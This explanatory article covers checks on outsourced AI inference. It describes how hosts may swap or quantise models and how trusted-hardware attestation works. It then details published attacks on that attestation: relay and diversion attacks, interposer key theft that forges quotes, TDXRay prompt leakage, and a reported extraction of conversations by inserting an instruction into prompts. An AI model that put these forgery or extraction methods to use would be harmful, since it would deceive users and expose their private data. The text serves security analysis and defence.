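# Peer Verification and Trusted Hardware as Checks on Outsourced AI Inference

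## Outsourced inference and the two ways of checking it

Inference means running a trained AI model on an input to get an output. Most people who use large language models outsource inference by sending a prompt over the internet to a provider, which runs the model and returns text. Users can't watch the computation, so they can't see whether the agreed model produced the text. Two methods provide evidence of whether it did. With trusted hardware, a chip in the provider's machine signs a statement of what code it is running. With peer verification, other computers repeat the calculation and vote on the provider's answer, and their owners stand to lose money if they cheat.

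Llama 3.1 405B is an open-weight model, which means that its maker, Meta, has published its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Its 405 billion weights fill 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, so a developer who wants to use the model might pay a hosting firm to run it instead of buying the machines. The firm charges for Llama 3.1 405B, but it could return a paragraph written by a much smaller model, and the developer could not tell from the text.

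### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It handles a prompt in two phases. In prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens together in one pass through its weights. In decoding, it generates the answer one token at a time, and each new token needs another pass because it depends on the tokens before it. Once the answer exists, a checker can run the prompt and answer through the model together, as in prefill, instead of generating the tokens one by one.

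Each decoding pass produces a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary, and the provider's software draws one token using a pseudo-random number generator that starts from a value called the seed. A second party with the same weights, settings and seed can repeat the draws. Two honest runs on the same prompt with different seeds will usually give different texts. Even when the seed is the same, outputs can diverge between machines that round numbers differently, so a checker has to allow some numerical tolerance.

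Both methods also use cryptographic hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and in practice nobody can find two files that give the same string. A developer who knows the hash of the official weights can therefore confirm that a downloaded copy is genuine, but not that a remote provider has loaded the same weights. A digital signature is evidence that the holder of a secret key signed a message, but not that the message is true. Peer verification also uses stake, which is money that a participant deposits and can lose if the others find that it cheated.

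### What a provider can do instead

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the main options for a provider that wants to save money. The provider can serve a smaller model from the same family, such as the 70-billion-weight Llama instead of the 405-billion one, or a model from another family. It can also quantise the promised model, storing each weight with fewer bits. Using eight bits instead of sixteen halves the memory and often speeds up inference, and the loss in quality is hard to see in the text. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the output of four models from that of their 8-bit versions, but accuracy never exceeded 52%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

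A more careful cheat mixes. It sends each request to the genuine model with probability *p* and to the substitute otherwise, so that the user sees answers from the blend

*P*mixed(*y*|*x*) = *p* · *P*spec(*y*|*x*) + (1 − *p*) · *P*alt(*y*|*x*),

where *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer, and "spec" and "alt" mark the specified and the substitute model. The closer *p* is to 1, the more samples an auditor needs. The provider can also look out for well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Or it can skip the computation and return a stored answer, a practice that Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, lists beside substitution and silent quantisation.

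Running the right weights does not protect users if the provider changes the model's input. The provider can add hidden instructions to the prompt, switch off a model's reasoning phase, or drop the early part of a long conversation. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested for dropped context with a scripted 25-turn conversation in which the user states a preference and later changes it. Over five runs, OpenAI's own GPT-4o service passed all fifteen memory checks. A model offered under the same name through one gateway, a service that forwards requests to several developers' models, passed six. Either truncated context or a weaker model could explain the failures.

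Finally, someone can edit the answer after it has been computed honestly. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that a gateway holds the whole exchange in readable form. The danger is greatest when the user's software acts on the reply. A coding agent runs the commands in a model's reply with the developer's permissions, so anyone who can edit the reply can insert a command that installs a malicious package. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for such insertions at 20 gateways and confirmed none in 3,332 responses to harmless coding and set-up requests. However, four gateways returned calls to external tools that the request had explicitly disabled.

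### Integrity, confidentiality and quality

An answer *y* has integrity if it is what the agreed model, run as agreed on the user's input, would produce. In symbols, *y* = *F*(*W*, *c*, *x*, *s*), where *W* is the agreed weights, *c* the agreed settings, *x* the user's prompt and *s* the seed. Without a fixed seed, a prompt has many legitimate answers, so an auditor has to use a statistical test instead. Cai and colleagues formulate this as a test of whether the provider's answers follow the same probability distribution as the specified model's. Such a test measures the provider's behavior over many requests, so a provider that cheats on one request in fifty may pass.

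Any check that a host ran the model "as agreed" needs a specification to check against. Hosts of the same open-weight model differ in quantisation, in the length of text they accept and in the safety filters they add, and *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) concludes that a model's name is not enough to identify what the user is buying. If the contract does not specify precision, a host that serves 8-bit weights has not broken it.

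Confidentiality means that only permitted parties can read the prompt, the answer or the model weights. It is independent of whether the provider runs the right model, so a provider can run the right model and still sell the transcripts.

Integrity is also different from quality. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's official service for Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% on MedQA, a set of medical examination questions, so the genuine model got about one question in six wrong. Three unofficial resellers claiming to offer the same model scored about 37%. Whether a single answer is right therefore does not show whether the claimed model produced it. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) reports that hosts of one open-weight model can also differ in quality in ways that their list prices do not reflect.

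### How often providers serve something else

The worst figures come from resellers of closed models, whose weights only the developer holds. By examining the code of 187 academic papers, Zhang and colleagues identified 17 "shadow APIs", services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 without disclosing where the requests go. They audited three in depth, chosen partly for popularity. Of 24 endpoints (each one model at one reseller), 11 failed a test that compares answers with each model's known output patterns. Lin and colleagues found a similar spread using a classifier that recognised 97% of GPT-5's answers on OpenAI's own service. At the gateways that offered the model, it recognised between 13% and 97% of answers as GPT-5's.

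Wu and colleagues tested more recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They compared the relays' answers with official ones and flagged seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price and two of the ten that did not, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.07). When they repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, the result changed for seven of 35 relay-model pairs. The test does not show which model a relay was running.

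Hosts of open-weight models, the kind our developer uses, have a much better record. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) tested 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to competing hosts. He asked each endpoint for one-word replies to requests such as "Name a sound" and compared the replies with those of 94 models. For 92 endpoints, the nearest match was the advertised model. One endpoint sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was almost certainly Google's Gemma 4, since it gave that name when asked and billed exactly the token counts that Gemma 4 produces. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official 8-bit release, but did not address the token counts. Another endpoint probably ran the right model with reasoning switched off. The other two cases remain unresolved.

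However, a search for the nearest model will miss a quantised copy of the right one, and finer tests flag many more differences. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) told apart 14 of 15 pairs of OpenRouter hosts that served the same model. They attributed this to quantisation and differences in low-level GPU code.

But a difference in a host's output does not prove fraud. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, counted tokens at 75 OpenRouter endpoints and found that 44% departed from the model's official prompt format, some because the host had inserted hidden instructions. They then changed the instructions given to five models, without changing the weights, and ran two established text-based tests. The tests wrongly reported a different model in 67% and 53% of the trials. A single blank space misled one of them on three of the five models. *DiFR*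 (2025), a small audit of hosts of Llama 3.1 8B, likewise suggests that an outdated prompt format caused much of the divergence at two of them.

On this evidence, wholesale substitution of open-weight models is rare on a public marketplace, while undisclosed changes of precision or prompt are common. Among unofficial resellers of closed models, substitution looks frequent enough to make the label unreliable. No good figure exists for how many providers swap only some of their answers. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the firm TokenRhythm Technologies, simulated a provider that replaced one answer in ten. With 200 requests, its test caught the main substitutes between 33% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the request settings. Under everyday settings, it almost never caught one deployment of an older release of the same model.

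Such audits also need dozens or hundreds of questions to assess a provider, and they cannot certify the one answer that our developer is about to act on.

### Proofs, peers and chips

In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could certify outsourced inference. It lets a provider show that a stated computation gave a stated output without revealing secrets such as the weights, and checking it takes far less work than repeating the computation. The obstacle is the time the provider needs to produce the proof. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) needed less than 25 seconds for GPT-2, a tiny model by present standards, and an older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds for a 7-billion-weight Llama, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Proving has since become much faster. *Sable* (2026) proves the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 at 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds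 per weight and token, or roughly 16 to 24 seconds for a thousand tokens. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) still complains that proofs take minutes per query, which is out of date for exchanges of that length. Yet a data-centre GPU working in bulk needs only a fraction of a millisecond per token to run such a model, so by rough arithmetic the proof takes on the order of a hundred times as much computing time as the answer. *Sable* also fixes every rounding step, which ordinary serving software does not, and it does not yet hide the weights, though that matters little if they are public. For everyday traffic on large models, few providers have reason to spend that much computing time on proofs.

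Peer verification checks a provider's work by repeating it instead of relying on a proof. Peers called verifiers run the agreed model on the same prompt and compare results, and a committee whose votes usually depend on stake accepts or rejects the answer. The user needs no special chip or new mathematics, but has to trust that honest participants hold most of the voting stake, that the verifiers really have the agreed weights, and that the tolerance for differences between results is wide enough to accept honest machines but narrow enough to reject a quantised model. The threat of losing the deposit is meant to make honesty cheaper than cheating. The method doesn't provide confidentiality by itself, since every verifier needs the prompt to repeat the work.

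Trusted hardware keeps the work on one machine and is meant to give the user reason to trust that machine. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor, or a protected virtual machine, meant to be shielded from the computer's owner and operating system. In a process called attestation, the chip hashes the code loaded there and signs the result, and the user compares the hash with that of the expected software. The user has to trust the chip's maker and the software behind the hash, and assume that nobody with access to the machine has broken the shielding. The shielding is also meant to hide the prompt from the provider. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) notes that a TEE can conceal the input, the program and the output, whereas a blockchain, which relies on many machines agreeing, offers no confidentiality of its own. Some of the survey's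 authors work for blockchain firms such as Flashbots and Ritual Labs.

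## What a hardware attestation proves

Suppose the firm that hosts Llama 3.1 405B for our developer offers to run the model inside a TEE. Before sending a prompt, the developer's software requests an attestation from the machine and checks it. The details differ between chip makers, but the steps are roughly the same.

### From the chip's key to the encrypted channel

Each chip leaves the factory with a secret that is meant to be impossible to extract. NVIDIA publishes little about its version, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues, in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed it from patents and experiments. They conclude that NVIDIA burns an identity key into fuses on its H100, a data-centre GPU, and that only one security processor on the GPU can access the key. AMD's firmware derives a signing key from the chip's secrets and the firmware's own version, so a chip running outdated firmware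 cannot sign as if it had the update.

When the host starts the protected program, the chip hashes the code as it loads. This hash is the measurement. With Intel's SGX it covers a single program, and anyone who has the same code can compute the hash independently. A protected virtual machine contains a whole operating system, and the chip hashes only the initial image, before the rest has loaded. Each piece of software then has to hash the next piece before starting it. Intel's TDX has registers that record these hashes by the rule

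*R*new = *H*(*R*old ‖ *H*(component)),

where *H* is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. The final value depends on every component and on their order, so software that loads later cannot erase the record of what came before. AMD's SEV-SNP has no such registers. Its initial image has to check whatever it loads next, or supply a software substitute for the registers.

The developer's software also sends a nonce, a random number used once, which stops the host from replaying an old quote. *SinClave* (2023) describes this exchange for TEEs in general. The TEE platform then computes a signature

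*σ* = Sign*sk*(*m*, *v*, *d*),

where *sk* is the secret signing key, *m* the measurement, *v* the firmware version and *d* a short field that the program inside the TEE fills in. The three values and the signature make up the quote. The platform signs *d* without interpreting it, so the meaning of *d* depends entirely on the program.

The developer's software doesn't already have this chip's public key, so the quote comes with a chain of certificates. The chip's maker uses a root key to sign a certificate for an intermediate key, and uses the intermediate key to sign a certificate for the chip's key. The software already has the root's public key, so it can check each certificate in turn. If they are all valid, Intel, AMD or NVIDIA certified the key that signed the quote. The software should also reject any *v* with known security holes.

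Next it compares *m* with a published hash. This is useful only if someone can link the hash to readable source code, so the provider publishes the source and build instructions, and an auditor builds the program and confirms that it has the same hash. If the build produces a different file each time, the hash identifies a program that nobody outside the provider has examined.

Nothing so far ties the quote to the developer's own connection, so a dishonest host could fetch a genuine quote from one machine and read the prompt on another. To prevent this, the program inside the TEE generates a key pair for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, and puts a hash of the public key into *d*, often together with the nonce. *A Holistic Approach for Trustworthy Distributed Systems with WebAssembly and TEEs* (2023) calls this channel binding, which means that the party at the other end of the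 encrypted connection is the one that was attested. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) proposed a popular form of it, RA-TLS, which places the attestation evidence inside the server's TLS certificate. Existing TLS libraries need no changes, and the client can check the evidence without contacting the chip maker.

### From the channel to a single answer

The quote describes a machine at start-up, but our developer wants to know about one paragraph of output. One way to connect the two is to release the decryption keys only to attested code. *SeSeMI* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, built on SGX. The model's owner and the user each attest a small key service, which is itself an enclave, and deposit their keys there. The service may release the user's request key only to an enclave that has a given measurement and is running a given model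 for that user. When an encrypted prompt arrives, the enclave that will run the model attests itself to the key service and receives the keys. It decrypts the model and the prompt, computes the answer and encrypts it with the request key. If the cipher also detects tampering, an answer that decrypts correctly must come from a holder of the request key, and only the user and attested code hold it.

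The other way is to sign each answer. The program in the TEE generates a signing key pair, puts a hash of the public key into *d*, and signs the hashes of the prompt and the answer together. The developer can keep this signature and show it to a third party in a dispute. An answer encrypted with a shared key wouldn't prove anything to the third party, because the developer could have produced it too.

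### What each kind of TEE isolates

| Technology | What it isolates | Remote attestation of its own | What the evidence covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | One program, the enclave | Yes | The enclave's initial code and data |
| Arm TrustZone | A "secure world" beside the normal operating system | No; device makers add their own | Depends on the device maker |
| Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine | Yes | The initial image, plus later components if the software records them |
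| AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | Yes | The initial image |
| NVIDIA GPU confidential computing | A GPU and its traffic with a protected virtual machine | Yes, for the GPU only | The GPU's identity, firmware and security settings |

SGX requires trusting the least code, because the operating system stays outside the enclave. But programmers have to split an application into trusted and untrusted parts or add a compatibility layer, and the enclave's memory is limited. TDX and SEV-SNP run ordinary server software with few changes, but a flaw anywhere in the virtual machine's operating system can expose the prompt. TrustZone divides an Arm processor, the kind in most phones, into a secure world and a normal world. It can protect a phone's keys from its apps, but a remote user has no standard way to verify what code is running in the secure world.

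Large language models need GPUs, and NVIDIA's GPU protection requires a virtual machine under TDX or AMD's SEV. The virtual machine holds the model and the prompt, checks the GPU's signed report and agrees on encryption keys with the GPU. All data between the two then passes through a buffer that the host can see but not decipher. Inside the GPU, the data is unencrypted and sits behind a firewall. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), the design omits memory encryption on the assumption that opening the GPU package and probing the memory is impractical.

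The GPU's report therefore shows that the GPU is genuine and is running approved firmware in the right mode, but not which model it is running. The developer has to get that from the virtual machine's measurement. Gu and colleagues also point out that an attacker who compromises the virtual machine has in effect defeated the GPU's protection too, because the virtual machine fully controls the GPU's configuration.

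### From a valid quote to an honest answer

Sellers of private inference invite the user to reason that the quote is valid, so the answer is honest. The argument needs at least six premises:

1. A genuine chip whose protection nobody has broken signed the quote.
2. The measurement matches code that the provider has published.
3. The measurement covers everything that shapes the answer.
4. The published code is correct and gives outsiders no way in.
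5. The user is connected to the machine that the quote describes.
6. The attested code produced this answer from this prompt.

Checking the signature and certificates supports only the premise about the chip, and only partly, because a forged quote can pass the same checks. In *DDRop* (September 2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues forged TDX attestation reports with a small device attached to the server's memory. Comparing hashes checks the match with published code. For the other premises, the user depends on how the provider has built the service.

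Hu and colleagues explicitly exclude physical and side-channel attacks and assume that the code in the enclave has no vulnerabilities. They think static analysis can ensure this because the code only loads a model and runs it. That is plausible for a small purpose-built program, but much less so for the general-purpose engines that serve large language models, which also accept administrative commands and change from week to week.

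### What the measurement leaves out

The most important thing an attestation can leave unproven is which model weights are running. In SeSeMI, the measurement covers the code that loads and runs the model but not the model itself, so the user has to trust the owner to have encrypted the right file under the right name. An owner who is also the provider could save money by replacing a Llama model that has 405 billion weights with one that has 70 billion, and the measurement alone would not reveal the change.

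A simple remedy, in principle, is to put the expected hash of the weights in the measured code and have the code load only weights that match it. Changing the model then requires changing the code, which changes the measurement. Serving software can also quantise weights as it loads them, so the measurement must cover the start-up options too. If the software accepts new weights while it is running, a check at start-up is out of date as soon as somebody uses that feature.

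A system prompt can be part of the measured configuration, where an auditor can read it, or it can arrive with each request, in which case the measurement doesn't cover it. The code for the sampler, which draws each token, is normally part of the serving engine and so is measured, but the temperature, length limit and seed usually come with the request. If those settings aren't encrypted, anyone who forwards the request can change them, and the attested code will then run correctly but with the wrong settings.

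Proxies are harder to classify because a service may have several. A proxy inside the TEE decrypts requests and passes them to the model, and the measurement should cover it. The measurement does not cover a gateway in front of the TEE. That gateway can do little harm if it handles only encrypted text that the attested code authenticates. Otherwise, it may be able to read or edit messages like any other middleman.

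Attestation can miss changes even to software that the measurement is supposed to cover. Contrast, from the German firm Edgeless Systems, lets customers run packaged applications in protected virtual machines, under generated policies that specify which packages may run. In August 2026 the firm published a critical advisory saying that the policies did not detect every substitution of one package for another. A measurement is also the same for every copy of a program. *SinClave* describes an attack that exploits this to obtain a user's secrets through an enclave the user already trusts. The paper's defence makes each enclave a singleton, so that the host cannot secretly start a second copy.

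### Whether the user has reached the attested machine

Two attacks can leave a user connected to a machine other than the one the quote describes. Press reports such as SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) have tended to treat them as one.

A diversion attack sends the client's connection to the wrong TEE. An ordinary TLS certificate ties a server's key to a name, such as the hosting firm's web address. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura's *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (2026) analyses RA-TLS and a proposed standard, TLS-a, which both send attestation evidence in place of that certificate. The client can then confirm that it has reached a TEE with the right code, but not whose TEE it is. An attacker could buy a suitable server, load the same public code, take as long as needed to break the server's protection, and divert our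 developer's connection there.

In a relay attack, the attacker holds the connection and presents a quote that belongs to another machine. CVE-2026-33697, a publicly catalogued software flaw, allows this attack in software that attests during the TLS handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree their encryption keys. It came out of work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden. According to *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, the affected software tied the evidence to a short-lived TLS key but not to the particular connection. An attacker who obtains that key can answer the client in the server's place and pass on the genuine quote, and all the client's checks will succeed.

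In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) tested seven methods of binding evidence to a connection using ProVerif, a tool that searches a formal description of a protocol for attacks. Four methods use a single value: the client's random number from the handshake, a separate nonce for the attestation, a value derived early in the handshake, or the server's public key. The other three combine these values. All seven failed, even though the models already included a fix for diversion, so a design that prevents diversion can still be vulnerable to relays.

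The official entry covers versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a confidential-computing system for AI, on both TDX and SEV-SNP. Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* lists three more vulnerable implementations: Meta's Private Processing, which serves WhatsApp; Edgeless Systems' Contrast; and a proof of concept from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body. The firm Privasys later acknowledged the flaw in its own software and had switched to attesting after the handshake by September 2026. The consortium had archived its code by then too. Sardar and colleagues still count Contrast and Meta's system as vulnerable.

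How much this matters depends on how the attacker gets the TLS key, and the relay fails if the TEE keeps its keys secret. NVD lists physical access to the server, side channels, and transient-execution attacks, which make a processor leak data through work it does speculatively and then discards. Weak random numbers could also expose a key, and a quote can authenticate that key without showing how the program generated it. Sardar and colleagues mention a fault that could make AMD's Zen 5 processors return poorly random values while reporting success, but they do not claim that it broke any attested connection.

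Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* argues that the researchers broke one protocol design, not the hardware or remote attestation itself. Anjuna sells confidential-computing software, but it is right about the cause of the flaw, and the researchers themselves recommend attesting after the handshake. The distinction is less comforting for users of an affected product, who cannot tell a relayed connection from a direct one.

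The repair is not finished either. TLS derives several keys in sequence, and the key that encrypts the prompt and the answer comes late. Sardar and colleagues doubt that attestation during the handshake can ever be bound to that key. In *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, written for Cocos AI, Oina and Miladinovic say that the company's redesigned software binds attestation to an earlier key, the one that protects the handshake messages, and that this resolves the reported flaw. In August 2026 Cocos AI published two further advisories, each rated 9.1 out of 10 for severity. One concerned a client that could accept AMD evidence with the field *d* empty or missing, which would leave the quote not tied to any connection.

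*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes TLSLatch, which needs no changes to the application. For each connection the server creates a fresh public value *Y*, and TLSLatch puts

*b* = *H*(Encode(server role, group, *Y*))

into the evidence, where "group" is the mathematical setting of the key exchange. The client computes *b* from the *Y* that it received and compares. Since *Y* is public, TLSLatch also has to establish that it came from a live connection inside the protected machine. Sardar's group holds that only a secret shared by both ends can stop a relay, so it would probably not be satisfied.

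*TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that diversion does harm only if the connection ends at a machine that the attacker can physically tamper with. If the evidence also shows that the machine belongs to an organisation where such tampering is infeasible, diversion and relays become mostly useless to the attacker. This works only if the user trusts that organisation with custody of the machine, and one purpose of attestation was to make such trust unnecessary.

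### Private inference in November 2026

Several firms already sell inference in TEEs to the public, and some of them had problems in November 2026. The security company Dragos had spent several months sending about two million prompts to popular AI services. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that each prompt contained a unique web address and fake login keys for an empty Amazon cloud account. If anyone tried a key, the researchers knew which prompt had leaked. At least three providers showed signs of a breach.

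In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), OpenRouter announced on 22 November that it had removed three providers from its marketplace. It had also withdrawn 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution, from its zero-data-retention list, which is for services that do not routinely store prompts. OpenRouter had not named the three providers by 1 December. Andrew Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, identifies them as "apparently" AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala, based on a post on X.

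Phala sells only TEE-based inference. Miller estimates that TEE providers together carry at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's roughly 25 trillion daily tokens, so one case in three is far more than their share. Three cases are too few to conclude that TEE providers leak more than others, but they show that a provider labeled "TEE" can still leak.

The breached Phala server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE, and the attacker also got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the protected area. Miller thinks the TEE would have stopped the theft if Phala had used it properly. An independent developer, Steve Phillips, had already reported similar problems with production traffic passing through software left in bypass mode. A client that required a valid quote and an attested channel should have refused to send anything to such a server. But a customer who sends readable prompts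 to a marketplace makes no such check and has to trust the marketplace to do it.

NEAR AI was using a TEE when attackers broke into its service. The service ran SGLang, an open-source engine for serving models, which has an administrative route for updating the weights. The route turns the data it receives back into running code, so operators are supposed to protect it with a password, but NEAR AI's configurations never set one. Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker used a second bug, in NEAR AI's own proxy, to reach one of the administrative routes from outside and run malicious code.

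Miller describes this as a case in which the TEE did its job, and the chip did shield the flawed software from the machine's owner as designed. That did not help the customers much. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says that on 8 November the attacker could have observed requests on the affected server, including those in confidential mode. The attacker also downloaded account details of about 100 users and reached 18 AI agents that were running outside the TEE. Anyone who can run code on an inference server can in principle alter its answers, so the flaw also threatened integrity.

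The weakness had been visible for months. The company teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI, had reviewed every software image NEAR AI had released since July. In August it noted that the control routes required no password, and in September that only the proxy shielded them from outside requests. It missed the bug in the proxy and the fact that one of the routes could run code. Attestation made these reviews possible by letting outsiders establish which software was running, but the reviewers still had to judge whether that software was safe.

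Venice resells inference from TEE providers and advertises end-to-end encryption, but its gateway had a weakness. The user's software sends a public key for the TEE to use when encrypting the answer. In the format Venice uses, this key is in an unencrypted header, which Venice's own server rewrites on every request. A researcher writing as KTibow pointed out that an insider, or anyone who broke into Venice's servers, could substitute another key and read the answers. KTibow also reported that Venice or Phala could extract the whole conversation by inserting an instruction to repeat everything said so far.

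Someone who had read an answer this way could also edit it and encrypt the edited version to the user's real key, because anyone can encrypt to a public key. The user would notice only by checking the attested code's signature on the answer. So even when the measurement is correct and the code is sound, a header outside both can determine who is able to read the answer.

Few people are paid to look for such gaps. Miller knows of one professional audit of this software, zkSecurity's 2025 review of dstack, which NEAR AI and Phala use to run their services and which Venice's encryption therefore also depends on. He knows of no private inference provider with a bug bounty that covers the software. Volunteers do most of the work. They retrieve the attestation evidence and look for ways the host could change what runs, or what the running software can access, without changing the evidence. Four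 volunteer reviews since March, including one by Miller, had examined the Venice code that contained the flaw, and all four missed it.

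## Physical possession of the machine and forged attestations

Every check the developer's software makes on a quote depends on the signing key never having left the chip. Anyone with a copy of the key can sign any message, and the certificates will still lead back to Intel. In September and October 2025, university researchers published three attacks on the memory of TEE servers. None needed more than about $1,000 of equipment, and two produced working copies of Intel signing keys.

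*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, which is building a blockchain that uses TEEs, separates three properties that people often conflate. Isolation keeps the machine's other software out of the protected memory. Measurement records which code and configuration the TEE loaded. Custody is physical control of the machine, which lets whoever has it tamper with the hardware or prevent others from doing so. Chip makers supply isolation and measurement. An ordinary quote contains no evidence about custody, so a Xeon processor in a guarded data centre and the same model in a garage produce equally good quotes. Before 2025 one could argue that this omission didn't matter, because nobody could impersonate a machine without its key.

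### The attacks of autumn 2025

All three attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and its memory. They work because server TEEs encrypt memory deterministically. The same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext, so an attacker can recognise repeated values or put old ones back. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues call deterministic encryption a step back from the SGX in Intel's older PC chips. Intel made the change to raise the amount of memory it could encrypt from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

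| Attack | Hardware affected | Cost and time | What the attacker gains | Services shown to be exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (September 2025) | Intel SGX on servers with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000; under 45 minutes | A signing key, and so forged SGX quotes | Secret, Phala, Crust and Integritee |
| Battering RAM (September 2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV on servers with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Read and write access to SGX memory, which puts signing keys at risk; sensitive data on AMD | None named in the university's announcement |
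| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with the newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000; about 15 minutes | An Intel signing key, and so forged SGX and TDX quotes; on AMD, keys held by a program in the TEE | BuilderNet, Secret and applications built on dstack |

The times come from the Ritual essay. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a press account that gives three minutes for TEE.fail, perhaps because that account counts less of the work. By either estimate, an attacker needs only a short time with the machine.

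The attacker needs physical access to the server's motherboard and, for TEE.fail, control of the operating system. A machine's owner can get both, and so could some other people. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, mentions data-centre maintenance staff and government surveillance programmes, and adds that Battering RAM leaves no trace. The low price was new. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000, and TEE projects had often dismissed physical attacks as practical only for well-equipped laboratories.

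Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap. They used a forged attestation to join the test network of Secret, a blockchain for confidential contracts, and received the secret seed given to its nodes. Researchers at the same universities then developed TEE.fail, which works on TDX machines with every security update. One forged TDX quote contained nonsensical measurements but still passed verification at Intel's highest trust level, "UpToDate", so checking the firmware version *v* does not help against this attack.

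Chuang and colleagues tried the attack on several kinds of service. One was BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. A dishonest operator could have read its secrets and traded ahead of its users without their noticing, though the Ritual essay adds that the researchers used a non-production copy. Dstack, the toolkit on which Phala and NEAR AI run their inference services, is closer to our developer's case. The researchers defeated the TDX protection of applications built on it, including a front end for a language model.

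Against Secret, the attackers read a node's private key out of its enclave and used it to obtain the master key that all the network's validators share. They did not need a forged quote, so better protection for the attestation key alone would not have prevented this.

On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the team recovered signing keys from encryption software running inside a protected virtual machine. This is serious, but it does not by itself let an attacker forge AMD quotes. Forging them does not always require physical access, since *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports using software alone to extract the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's older EPYC Milan processors. Hardware attacks have also continued, with the *DDRop* forgeries of TDX reports dating from September 2026.

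### What a provider can do with a stolen key

A stolen signing key harms integrity as much as secrecy. Suppose the host has promised Llama 3.1 405B but wants to serve the 70-billion-weight model instead. Once it extracts the signing key from one genuine machine, it can sign a quote with any contents it chooses. For *m* it uses the hash of the published code, for *v* the latest firmware version, and for *d* the hash of a TLS key it generated, together with the developer's nonce. The signature is valid, the measurement matches and the channel binding holds, even though the computer at the other end is running the smaller model with no TEE switched on.

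Signed answers don't solve the problem, because the developer trusts the signing key on the basis of its hash in *d*, and the host chose *d*. A key service that releases secrets only to attested code would also release them to the forger, who could then read users' prompts and a private model's weights.

NVIDIA's attestation did not prevent this in practice. Chuang and colleagues took a GPU attestation from a different computer, presented it as their own, and ran their workloads without TEE protection while the check passed. The GPU's report could be genuine, but the virtual machine's forged quote no longer tied the GPU to the right software.

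The theft also needs to succeed only once, because a stolen key can sign quotes for any number of machines, including machines with no TEE hardware. Intel can revoke the certificate of a compromised chip, but it first has to learn of the theft. These attacks are not evidence that a commercial inference provider has cheated in this way, since researchers carried them out, largely on test systems. But a provider that did so could pass all the attestation checks that a customer normally makes.

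### Prompts that leak from a genuine TEE

A host can also learn what users write without forging an attestation. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) developed TDXRay, a software attack on Intel TDX that needs no physical access. Before a language model processes a prompt, a tokenizer looks up each piece of the text in a table to find the corresponding token. The host cannot read the encrypted table, but it can observe which parts of memory the virtual machine accesses and work out the words from the pattern.

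*TDXRay* (2026) reports that one recording of these memory accesses is enough to recover a prompt reliably. *OTRO* (2026), which examines a defence, reports that the reconstructed prompts were over 90% similar to the originals across several model families. The attack worked on all three generations of Xeon processor tested. A protected GPU does not prevent the leak, which happens on the CPU before the GPU starts.

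TDXRay lets the host observe a computation but not change it, so the agreed model still runs, the quote is still genuine and the answer is the one the model computed. This doesn't affect a developer who only wants to know whether Llama 3.1 405B wrote a paragraph, but one who pasted a client's medical records into the prompt may have lost the confidentiality that the TEE was meant to provide. However, Hornetz and colleagues also used TDXRay to recover a secret key from a form of AES encryption that researchers commonly use to test such attacks. If a program in a TEE handled its TLS or signing keys in an equally leaky way, the host could steal them and then alter the answers.

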